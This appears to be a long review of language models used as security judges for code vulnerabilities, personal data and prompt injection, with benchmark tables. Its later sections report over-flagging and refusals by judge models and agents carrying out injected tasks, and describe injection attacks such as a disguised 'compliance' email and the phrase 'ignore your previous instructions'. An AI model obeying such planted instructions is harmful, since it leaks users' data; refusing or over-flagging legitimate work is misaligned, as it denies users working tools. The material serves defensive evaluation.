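| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% |

Dahiya and colleagues work at the organisation behind the model in the first row, and they use the results to argue for specialised security models like it, so they have an interest in the general models doing badly. Their model's lead over Codex also rests on very few cases. It raised seven false alarms on 72 harmless functions, while Codex raised 11. GPT-5.4 ran without its reasoning mode, and stronger models have appeared since.

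The high false-positive rates are still hard to dismiss, since *REVA* found similar ones with different models and code. If one function in 100 were vulnerable, about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false even at Codex's rates.

### What the function alone leaves out

Sometimes a function doesn't contain enough information for a judge to decide whether it is secure. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a flaw in software for managing research records. The function that publishes a draft checks that the user has permission to publish, but it doesn't tell the check which draft is involved. The functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts, elsewhere in the project, do. Because the default policy lets any user publish, someone could publish another person's draft. A judge that sees only the publishing function sees a permission check and has no way to know that it is inadequate.

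DREA divides the search between two models. A planner generates a hypothesis about what could go wrong and a request for specific evidence, such as how similar functions check permissions. A smaller model searches the project and returns a summary. Sun and Meng tested DREA on 100 pairs from Python projects and compared it with the planner model judging each function alone.

| Planner model | Pairs right, function alone | Pairs right, with DREA | False-positive rate, function alone | False-positive rate, with DREA |
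|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 42% | 32% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7 | 26% | 34% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 30% | 25% | 28% |

All three models performed at about chance level or worse when they could not see the rest of the project. Seeing it helped them get more pairs right, though still fewer than half. Most of the gain came from catching vulnerable functions they had previously judged safe, and false alarms did not generally fall.

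More code alone is not enough. Giving DeepSeek the whole source file raised its score from 19% to only 26%. When it searched the project without a separate helper, it got 24% of the pairs right and flagged 64% of the patched functions. Sun and Meng suspect that the volume of raw code overloaded DeepSeek, but they can't be sure because DREA also adds a second model.

Even with DREA, judges got at most 20% of access-control pairs right. DeepSeek got 69% right for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's input ends up as code in a web page. A judge can follow that input through the code to the output, but a missing permission check leaves no visible trace in the code. These categories contain few pairs, so the percentages are uncertain.

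Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, focused on this harder kind of flaw. One of their cases is a function in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines, that changes how long libvirt waits for a reply from a virtual machine. Every line in the function is correct, but it lacks the check that comparable functions use to reject users with read-only access. Such a user could set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the service.

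Antaeus first ranks a project's functions by how likely they are to matter for security. For each function near the top, it gives the model the surrounding definitions and a summary of the project's users, protected resources and outside interfaces. The model then lists the sensitive operations and the conditions that would make each one safe. Antaeus drops a concern if the model raised it about many similar operations in the same project, because such repetition usually reflects a convention, not a mistake.

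Across 35 C and C++ projects, each with one known flaw, Antaeus with Claude Opus 4.7 found and correctly explained 20 of the flaws in at least one of three runs. The same model found 9 when it judged each function in isolation. The best competing agent, which also used Opus 4.7 and had Antaeus's ranking, found 13. Removing the project summary reduced Antaeus's count to 11, and removing the surrounding definitions reduced it to 13.

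However, there were about 87 false alarms for every known flaw found. Armillotta and colleagues counted every report that didn't match a known flaw as false, so some of these may be real flaws that nobody had documented. A security team would still have to check them all.

Project context does not always help. In *REVA*, removing it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lbath and Amini suggest that PrimeVul's short functions already contain most of the useful evidence. REVA also adds a fixed package of context, while DREA looks for evidence about a particular suspicion. The benefit is clearest for flaws like the missing permission checks, where the deciding evidence is elsewhere in the project.

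A model can also flag vulnerable code correctly but for the wrong reason, and a developer who follows its explanation may then fix the wrong line and leave the flaw in place. Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare the models' explanations with the documented flaws, after checking that its assessments agreed closely with those of two security researchers. With DREA, DeepSeek flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions, but only 36 of its explanations matched the documented flaw. Across all models and set-ups, between 26% and 55% of the correct flags had a faulty explanation. Some of those explanations may describe a different, real problem, since the scoring accepted only the documented one. The results are still far from the 99.5% in Farrag's study, where the judge had a precise requirement and the faults were mostly small planted changes.

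### Confirming a flaw by running it

AI agents' recent success in finding vulnerabilities might seem to conflict with the weak results above. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel and built a working exploit for each that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. The search cost about $1,280 per flaw.

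These agents had a different job from a judge that reads code, which must give a verdict on every function, including the harmless ones. An agent looking for flaws can try an attack, discard it if it fails and report only what works. A working exploit is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

*SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, reports that independent firms assessed 1,752 findings from one effort and confirmed 90.6% of them. This figure measures precision, so it can't be compared with the false-positive rates of 15–46% in the May 2026 test. It also doesn't measure how many flaws the agents missed.

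The test that confirms a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. To find out whether a web application let one user read another's records, Dahiya and colleagues had an agent log in as both users and check whether the attacker received the victim's data. The model can still introduce errors if it makes the final decision. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made that decision, their agents reported 48 real flaws and 45 false ones across five test applications.

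*Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for Python code. One agent proposes possible vulnerabilities, and another counts a flaw as confirmed only if an attack produces visible evidence when the code runs. If several attacks fail, the label is "not triggered" and the code may still be unsafe, because the agent may not have found the right attack. Running code can show that a flaw exists much more easily than it can show that none does.

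Many reports still lack this evidence. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates from a sample of published security advisories that about half had no proof that the flaw was exploitable. It recommends treating a model's finding as a potential vulnerability until it is confirmed.

Confirmation is also harder for some software. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) contrasts ordinary programs, which an agent can run and observe, with the firmware inside devices, which requires either laborious emulation or the physical device to test. Logic flaws pose a different problem. The program may run normally while allowing something it should forbid, so the test needs a clear statement of what the program should allow. Models can find these flaws too. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that Anthropic's tests of four approaches to logic bugs found flaws in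 macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler.

Building an exploit for every suspicious function would be too slow for a filter that has to keep up with a coding assistant. REVA takes about a second per function, while VulTriage takes two to nine minutes and still only produces a judgment without proving the flaw. Lbath and Amini plan to use the fast check to choose which functions to send to a slower agent that tries to prove the flaw, but they have not yet tested whether this finds more vulnerabilities for the same money.

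## Detecting personal data

Personal data such as a phone number or a diagnosis is in the text itself, whereas a missing permission check may leave no trace in a function. A detector of personal data has to mark the span, the exact stretch of text that contains the item, and give it a type, such as name, phone number or health condition. Much of this task suits a language model because an organisation can list the types in advance, and the evidence for each one is usually in the span or a few words away.

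Privacy Filter is a small model that OpenAI released in April 2026 to find and mask personal data. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) measured how much nearby words help it. The model found 58% of items that appeared alone, such as a bare string of digits, and 86% when a clue like "This is my home landline number" came first. For phone numbers, recall rose from 32% to 92%. In another test, the user said that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later in the chat. Recall fell as the gap between the clue and the number grew.

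### How three kinds of detector handle one sentence

The sentence "Maria Keller, whose Social Security number ends in 6789, has asthma" contains a full name, part of an identity number and a health detail.

A regular expression is a pattern of characters, and a typical one for US Social Security numbers matches three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens. It matches 123-45-6789 even in untidy text, but it doesn't match 6789 alone. A pattern for any four digits would also match years, prices and room numbers. Names and illnesses have no fixed format, so rule-based tools need other components to detect them. Presidio, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft, combines regular expressions with a model that recognises names. It would probably find "Maria Keller" but miss "asthma" unless someone had added a recogniser for health conditions.

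Privacy Filter, a trained tagger, splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token 33 scores. One score is for "not personal data". The other 32 cover eight types of personal data, with four scores per type for whether the token begins a span, continues it, ends it or is the whole span. A decoding step then chooses the best-scoring valid sequence of labels, so a name that begins must also end. "Maria" would begin a name and "Keller" would end it. The words "Social Security number" might be enough for the tagger to mark 6789 as an account number. But none of the eight types covers health, so Privacy Filter can't label "asthma" as a health detail without further training.

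A prompted model receives the sentence with instructions and generates a list of items and their types, such as "asthma" with the type "health". Adding a type can take one line in the prompt. A program then searches the original text for each item to find its position, which fails if the model changed the wording. The model can also leave items out. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) found that models regularly overlooked people's names in ambiguous contexts, even in short texts.

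In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested Presidio and a small prompted model, Qwen2.5 3B, on 560 synthetic sentences with missing punctuation, typing errors, abbreviations and other irregularities. The table shows recall for seven types.

| Type | Presidio | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 100% | 92% |
| IP address | 100% | 86% |
| Person's name | 95% | 78% |
| Email address | 95% | 94% |
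| Phone number | 76% | 100% |
| Credit card number | 70% | 54% |
| Location | 46% | 47% |

Presidio and Qwen had similar recall (78% and 79%) over all the types scored for each system. Qwen had the higher F1 (0.85 against 0.76) because it raised fewer false alarms. Presidio treated many ordinary numbers as dates, and about half of the dates of birth it reported were wrong.

Qwen2.5 3B often labelled credit card numbers as Social Security numbers and included city names in longer address spans. These count as misses, but a system that masks everything it finds would still have hidden the text. The type of data matters more when it determines the response, such as when a company logs phone numbers but blocks messages with card numbers. In another 14 cases, Qwen returned output that a program could not read, so it detected nothing. Qwen is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are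 weak evidence about theirs.

### The REDACT comparison

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches on a much wider range of data. The team, from the software company ServiceNow, had a language model write 13,427 fictional records in 25 languages, ranging from emails and chat transcripts to system logs. The records contain 324,078 labelled items of 51 types, including partial items such as the last four digits of an identity number.

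The team ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. GLiNER is a small model that tags whatever types the user names. The prompted models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the same instructions. The main F1 score counts a detection as correct if it overlaps a labelled item of the same type, while the exact score requires the same start and end.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | Recall on high-sensitivity data |
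|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 74% |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 57% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 42% |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 7% |

The prompted models led in every language. GPT-4.1 found 78% of partial items and Claude 84%, while Presidio found only 2%. But language models succeed at detecting personal data only in the sense that they do better than the alternatives. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.636 would mean that the detector missed 36% of the items and that 36% of its flags were wrong. Claude also missed 23% of the high-sensitivity items, which include health, religion, sexual orientation and criminal records.

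Presidio scored 7% on those items partly because many of the 51 types were outside its scope. By one count, it recognises 18. A team could add recognisers for some of the missing types, but a list of every illness or religious practice in 25 languages would be hard to maintain.

The prompted models' results on sensitive data may be better than they would be on real messages. Vats and colleagues point out that generated text often states sensitive facts in distinctive words, such as "Religion: Catholic". A real message might only imply the same kind of fact, for example by asking to move a lunch meeting because of Ramadan.

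Other features of the benchmark lower the scores. Its rules count every full name as three items (the full name, the first name and the last name), so a detector that returns only "Maria Keller" misses two. Masked text such as "[NAME]" also counts as an item, although missing it would expose nobody. An F1 of 0.636 therefore doesn't directly measure how much personal data would leak.

Newer models probably do better. *PrivacyBench V2.5*, a benchmark from the data-privacy company Tonic.ai, lists GPT-6 Astra at 90.1% and Claude Opus 5 at 89.9%. Tonic.ai's own product came first, at 95.3%. These scores cover both finding personal data and replacing it with consistent fictional data, so they are not comparable with REDACT's.

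### Where trained taggers do better

Prompted models don't win on every dataset. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks and compares it with GPT-4o on six of them, all English. GPT-4o did better on three of those six.

| Dataset | Privacy Filter F1 | GPT-4o F1 | Presidio F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, general synthetic text | 0.855 | 0.543 | 0.431 |
| Kiji, customer support | 0.596 | 0.420 | 0.430 |
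| Nemotron, general synthetic text | 0.559 | 0.478 | 0.438 |
| SPY, medical consultations | 0.464 | 0.702 | 0.273 |
| SPY, legal questions | 0.453 | 0.587 | 0.285 |
| Gretel, financial documents | 0.554 | 0.576 | 0.388 |

On the customer-support data, GPT-4o scored slightly below Presidio. Uppala suggests that GPT-4o often got the boundaries wrong in highly structured text, where scoring required an exact match, but did not test this explanation. The comparison shows that the ranking in REDACT depends on the data and the scoring. Because GPT-4o is an old model, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a tagger would beat the best prompted models of late 2026.

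Definitions matter as much here as in Jawad and colleagues' test. The SPY datasets count information as personal data only if it is about the person asking the question, so a detector that marks the name of a patient's doctor raises a false alarm. GPT-4o had 95% recall on the medical questions, but its F1 of 0.702 implies a precision of only about 56%.

De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter could learn such a rule from examples. Training on 10% of the SPY training data raised its token-level precision from 41% to 96% and recall from 80% to 96%. A prompted model might learn the same rule from a sentence in its instructions, but Uppala simply asked the model for all personal data.

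Some labels are also wrong. De Bourcy and colleagues reviewed unlabeled items that Privacy Filter had flagged in another AI4Privacy dataset. GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 decisions they checked. When these items were no longer counted as errors, Privacy Filter's measured precision rose from 94.0% to 96.8%. The researchers made no similar correction for items the model had missed, because GPT-5.4 agreed with people on only 85% of those. The corrected score therefore accounts only for labeling mistakes that had counted against the model.

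Labels explain part of the even worse results in *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which merged ten datasets and tested eight rule-based and trained systems on a sample. Presidio came first with an F1 of just 0.14. However, about a quarter of the items in that sample were accounting entries such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data. Presidio also scored zero on 80 IP addresses, although it had found every IP address in Zafar and Nowaczyk's sentences. Converting between different labels or text positions probably caused some of these failures. Jha did not test a prompted model, so the low scores are not evidence that one would do better.

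### False alarms in ordinary conversations

Most of these benchmarks are full of personal data. REDACT, for example, averages 24 items per record. But a company that screens chatbot conversations may find no personal data in most of them, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags.

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (October 2026), Hsu and Berlin of Cisco addressed this problem by comparing their own small tagger with Privacy Filter and two versions of GLiNER. They ran the detectors on 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. For each type of data, they set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured recall on AI4Privacy and Nemotron at those thresholds.

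All the detectors still found at least 98% of the email addresses, which have a distinctive format. Other types were harder to detect. On AI4Privacy, NVIDIA's version of GLiNER found 69% of the credit card numbers and 49% of the Social Security numbers, while Cisco's tagger found 98% and 92%. The gap nearly disappeared on Nemotron, where both found at least 98% of each. NVIDIA had trained its model on other data from the same collection.

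Cisco's tagger had an advantage because GPT-5 Mini had relabelled both its training data and the test sets according to Cisco's definitions. When the same output was scored against AI4Privacy's original labels, recall on Social Security numbers fell from 92% to 24%.

Many of the original labels are hard to defend. One marks a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", where nothing mentions a passport. For five types of identity and card numbers, Hsu and Berlin searched the text for words that name the type, such as "passport". Such words appeared in 54% of the examples that both sets of labels accepted, but in only 0.24% of those that Hsu and Berlin's own labels had removed. Two other models reviewed a sample of the removals and agreed with about 70% of them. The rest include numbers with a recognisable national format, such as a Swiss social security number, which a well-informed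 detector could identify without any clue from the surrounding text.

The 0.1% limit applies to each type of personal data separately, so with 12 types, up to about 1.2% of conversations could trigger a false alarm.

Hsu and Berlin did not test a prompted model. A model that returns a list of items has no threshold to adjust, so the study can't show how many false alarms one would raise in ordinary conversations, or how much recall it would lose if a team made its prompt stricter.

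Rules can also over-flag badly. *TIDES* (2026), a dataset on how groups interact, first used regular expressions to remove personal data from Korean text. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 91%, which may mean the share of flags that were wrong. A prompted Qwen model reduced the errors substantially, but people still had to make 375 corrections.

### Sensitivity and relevance

A judge that finds an item of personal data still has to decide how sensitive it is. REDACT's three-level scheme rates Maria Keller's asthma as high-sensitivity and her name and partial identity number as medium. It rates nationality as low but ethnicity as high. Context also matters, because "Religion: Hindu" in an employee record discloses something about a person, while the word "religion" in a policy on hate speech does not.

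Vats and colleagues had two people check the labels of 510 items. The annotators almost always accepted the types and spans, but they disagreed more about sensitivity. They agreed on 90.5% of the sensitivity levels, with a kappa of only 0.25. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 87%, as one would expect if each person approved most of the proposed levels. The low kappa therefore means that when one annotator objected to a level, the other usually didn't, not that they saw sensitivity completely differently. Three models that rated the quality of the records also gave sensitivity their lowest scores.

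A personal detail can also be sensitive and still necessary. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain who asks how to feel less tired after long shifts, and who also mentions living in Springfield and having two children. A filter that masks every personal detail would remove the job and the back pain, which the assistant needs to give a useful answer. A better filter would keep those and mask the town and the children.

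The researchers tested whether models could make this distinction on 200 synthetic questions and 150 excerpts from Reddit. GPT-4.1-mini found 94% of the personal details in the synthetic text and 91% in the Reddit excerpts. Among the details it located correctly, it judged relevance correctly 84% of the time on the synthetic text but only 69% on Reddit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on about 2,100 examples, reached 93% and 80%. It can also run on an organisation's own computers, whereas a prompted model from an outside provider receives the personal data before it is masked.

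Relevance is probably harder to judge in practice. For 100 of the Reddit excerpts, the researchers wrote the questions so that the correct labels would be clear. Real questions can depend on specialist knowledge. For example, someone asking about a visa may not know whether their age or degree affects the answer, and the annotator may not know either. In *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from Jha's, the models were also adequate at basic detection but struggled to decide which details a request required, especially when the text described several people.

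## Detecting prompt injection

A phone number is personal data no matter who wrote it, but whether a sentence is a prompt injection depends on where it came from. "Forward this file to Anna" is an ordinary request when the user types it, but an attack when it appears in a calendar entry written by a stranger. A judge that sees only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

To detect prompt injection, a judge needs the user's request, the identity of the text's author, and the assistant's permissions. If the user told the assistant to deal with the action items in a colleague's email, an instruction in that email to forward a file to Anna is part of the task. The author's identity matters because an outsider could send an email that looks like the colleague's. Permissions matter too. If the operator forbids sending files outside the company and Anna works elsewhere, the assistant should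 not forward the file, even if the user's request seems to cover it.

Judges in published tests often receive less information than this. Liu's judges received the user's request, the tool's name and its output, but no information about who had written the text or what the agent was permitted to do. In Jawad and colleagues' test of indirect injections, the judge was given only the outside content.

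### Harmless instructions and disguised attacks

Many detectors treat any instruction in outside data as an attack. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AlignSentinel* why this causes false alarms. For example, a writing assistant may call a grammar tool that returns the instruction "use active voice for clarity", and following it helps with the user's task. Jia and colleagues therefore sort texts into three groups: those with instructions that conflict with the task, those with instructions that support it, and those with no relevant instructions. Only the first group contains injections. Common benchmarks, including AgentDojo, contain almost no supporting instructions, so a detector that flags every instruction can still score well on them.

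Attackers can also make a harmful instruction look like part of the job. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring. Its list of action items tells the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails about new employees.

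OpenAI says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this kind of social engineering, and that filters usually miss them. The company compares the filter's job to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Here, the judge would have to know whether the employer uses such a system.

### Fifteen detectors and two judges

Liu's October 2026 study tested detectors on the kind of text an agent receives from its tools. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and saved the outputs. This gave him 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. He then planted attacks wherever the benchmark allows them, ran the same calls again and labelled every changed output as injected. Using three attack templates, he collected 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. All the attacks were instructions to take some action.

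The other agent benchmark, τ-bench, has no built-in attacks, so Liu added his own to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. This gave him 584 injected outputs to compare with 1,533 harmless ones. He also used BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

He ran fifteen dedicated detectors (small models trained to recognise injections) and prompted two general models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to act as judges. The table shows the share of injections that some of these models caught when the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate.

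| Detector or judge | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Sheltron | 20% | 95% | 57% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 57% | 54% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 55% | 78% | 8% |

The judges caught 54–78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs did better on both, although it is less than a twentieth the size of the judges.

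PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. It gave the highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. Raising the threshold enough to pass the harmless outputs cut the detection rate to 2.1%, because so many of them scored as high as the attacks.

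A detector's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Liu measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The ranking by false alarms was more stable, with a tau of 0.67 between the same two agent benchmarks.

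The individual AgentDojo percentages are less precise than they look. The 585 harmless outputs come from 195 tool calls, each counted once per attack template, so one or two unusual outputs determine where the 1% threshold falls. For the Llama judge, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 75%. Liu also set each threshold using the same harmless outputs he used for scoring, which favours every method.

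### What the training data explains

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it, including complete emails and tables. None of the attacks in his BIPIA test were in that data, but they came from the same source as the training attacks, and BIPIA inserts both into the same kinds of text. The 95.1% therefore shows that PIGuard can recognise new attacks in a familiar setting.

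PIGuard was no better at catching attacks inside tool outputs when its training data had included them as short prompts. For τ-bench, Liu used 62 attack instructions from a collection called InjecAgent, and 53 of them were in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 56% of those containing one of the other nine. The comparison is rough because nine attacks is a small sample.

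Horizon-Labs's detector was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the relevant training sources and found no attack from any of the three benchmarks. He concludes that a detector works on inputs that look like its training inputs. His conclusion rests on two detectors, because other developers published too little about theirs for him to check. His search could also find only exact copies of the attacks.

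Horizon-Labs probably succeeds without seeing the user's request because benchmark attacks are easy to recognise from their wording, so its success may not contradict the idea that a detector needs context. AgentDojo's templates address the model directly with phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", and its harmless outputs rarely contain instructions. For another benchmark, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write injections separately for each of 80 simulated agents and included supporting instructions among the harmless texts. On that benchmark, Prompt Guard 2 missed between 70% and 100% of the injections in tool responses, depending on the domain.

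Giving a detector the user's request doesn't solve the problem either. Sheltron is the only one of Liu's fifteen detectors that can take the request as a separate input. With the request added, its false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4% to 70%. Its documentation doesn't describe this use, so it probably wasn't trained to compare the request with the text it checks.

### What the judges missed

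The two judges did worst on BIPIA, whose attacks have more varied goals than AgentDojo's. The Qwen judge caught 61–69% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by reversing the text.

Nearly every method missed most of the attacks that BIPIA calls task-irrelevant, which ask the assistant to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of them, the next best detector caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%. These misses may matter less in practice, since an unwanted poem in an answer does far less damage than a leaked file.

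The judges' instructions explain some of the gap. Liu asked whether the text tried to make the assistant "perform actions or tasks the user did not ask for" and told the judges to ignore ordinary requests between people. Reversing an answer is arguably neither an action nor a new task. But an unrelated task does fit the description, so the wording can't fully explain why the judges missed attacks that used one. The wording might also lead a judge to pass the email in OpenAI's example, because much of it reads like an ordinary request from a colleague.

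Liu tried only this one prompt, and the wording can make a large difference. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *PromptArmor* that GPT-3.5 had not learned what "prompt injection" meant. Adding a definition to its prompt cut the share of injections it missed on AgentDojo from 60% to 16%, but raised its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 11%.

Liu's results also come from fixed attacks, whereas real attackers adapt to a detector they know. In addition, a language-model judge has to read the hostile text.

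### Whether stronger models close the gap

Shi and colleagues asked a general-purpose model to find any injected text in a tool output and copy it out, so that a program could delete it before the agent read the rest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each missed fewer than 1% of the injections on AgentDojo and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless outputs. This protection reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent from 55% to at most 0.5%.

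Model size made a large difference. Qwen3 0.6B flagged 63% of the harmless outputs, and when it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of the injections instead. Qwen3 8B missed 27% without reasoning and 16% with it, while Qwen3 32B made almost no errors. Liu's Qwen2.5 7B judge missed 22.5% on AgentDojo at its default threshold, close to the result for Qwen3 8B. His judges therefore probably missed so many of AgentDojo's attacks mainly because they were small.

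AgentDojo is an easy test, however. Abbasi and colleagues showed that a search for five fixed phrases would find almost all the attacks in their AgentDojo runs. A judge can therefore do well by recognising those phrases, without working out whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request.

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptArmor on four kinds of BIPIA task, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. On average, attacks succeeded 43.5% of the time without protection and 41% with PromptArmor. A larger model might have done better, but the result shows that PromptArmor's prompt alone is not enough to reproduce its AgentDojo performance on other data.

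The best evidence on current models comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026). Researchers at Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity collected web pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the injections unchanged and replaced private details in the surrounding text. Each attacked page has a copy without the injection, so a judge can't score well by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks.

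They tested sixteen models on 9,175 of these pairs and trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on others. The table shows results for some of these models on the pages' HTML, with recall calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained on similar pages) | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% |
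| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1% |

Stronger models catch far more injections than Llama 3.1 8B, but most also flag many harmless pages. If one page in 100 contained an injection, about 6% of GPT-6 Astra's flags and 17% of Opus 5.5's would be correct. GPT-6 Astra's false-positive rate is similar to the lower rates in Dahiya and colleagues' vulnerability test, and much higher than in Farrag's study, where newer judges rejected 4% of correct short programs.

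Refusals can affect a judge's measured false-positive rate. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25–30% of the pages. Its false-positive rate on HTML was 7% for the pages it judged and 24% when Chen and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag.

Some of the false alarms may come from the prompt. While building the dataset, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to confirm that every clean page was harmless. In the test, which used a detection prompt from an earlier version of the benchmark, the same model flagged a quarter of those pages. A different prompt might therefore reduce the false alarms, but it might also make the model miss more injections.

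Recall is probably lower on real attacks than in this test. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each voted twice on every candidate page, and a page counted as attacked only if it received at least four of the six votes. This removed injections that strong models tend to miss. Of the remaining injections, 96% are explicit instructions, so the test provides little evidence about attacks like the restructuring email.

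The collection process also gives a rough idea of precision in real use. The browser agent's own language-model classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The vote confirmed 58,036 pages, including some from other sources. Even if all of them had come from the classifier, the vote would have confirmed only about one in ten of its flags.

BrowseSafe-Guard's training pages went through the same process as its test pages, which gives it the same advantage that PIGuard has on BIPIA. Liu's results suggest that it could do much worse on emails or database records. It is still attractive for a company that screens web pages, because it costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

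The format of a page also affects detection. When the researchers converted the HTML to Markdown, a simpler text format, every injection remained intact, but recall fell by 14–16 percentage points for some attack types, such as those that try to change the assistant's role. It fell by only 4 points for attacks that openly tell the model to ignore its instructions. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 was 0.38 on screenshots, compared with 0.78 on its best text format.

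A frontier model can also fail at the related task of judging whether an agent's run was risky after its tools returned misleading information. In *Trust No Tool* (2026), GPT-5.4 flagged about 76% of the malicious runs but more than 80% of the harmless ones, so a flag was no evidence that a run was malicious. The researchers describe the model as paranoid and argue for training a judge on examples of both malicious and harmless runs.

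### Judging whether an attack succeeded

Deciding whether a known injection worked is easier than detecting one, because the judge can be told what the attacker wanted. Datta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the user's task, the injected task, the surrounding text and the agent's answer. On a sample of 100 answers, the model and human reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.92. The judge only had to match each answer to one of the two stated tasks.

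The same model did badly when the answer was a single word. It often treated a legitimate "yes" or "no" as a sign that the attack had worked, which made attacks look more successful than they were. This mistake is understandable, since "yes" could answer either the original task or the injected one. For those cases, the researchers replaced the judge with a search for the words that the injected task called for.

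A judge that reads only the final answer can also miss a successful attack. One defence in the tests has a separate model paraphrase outside text before the agent sees it. Few attacks seemed to succeed, but in 83% of cases the paraphrasing model had carried out the injected task itself, which left the agent's answer clean. If the paraphrasing model had been able to send emails, it could have done damage that a check of the agent's answer would have missed.

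Measured attack success also depends on how success is defined. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide whether agents had followed the injections on attacked pages, and compared the results with whether the same models, acting as judges, had flagged those pages. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of the pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. In a separate test, an attack counted only if a fixed check confirmed that the attacker's goal had been met, and the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2% of tasks. The tests used different set-ups, but the gap suggests that in many of the cases in the first test, the agent complied only partially or harmlessly.

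Across all fifteen models that acted as agents, 74% of the injections a model followed were ones it had flagged when asked to look for attacks. A model's score as a judge is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will behave as an agent.

### Reading a model's internal signals

A detector can also use the internal values that a language model computes as it processes the text. These include attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, and activations, the numbers that represent the text at each layer. Both are available to anyone who runs an open-weight model, but usually not to customers of a closed one.

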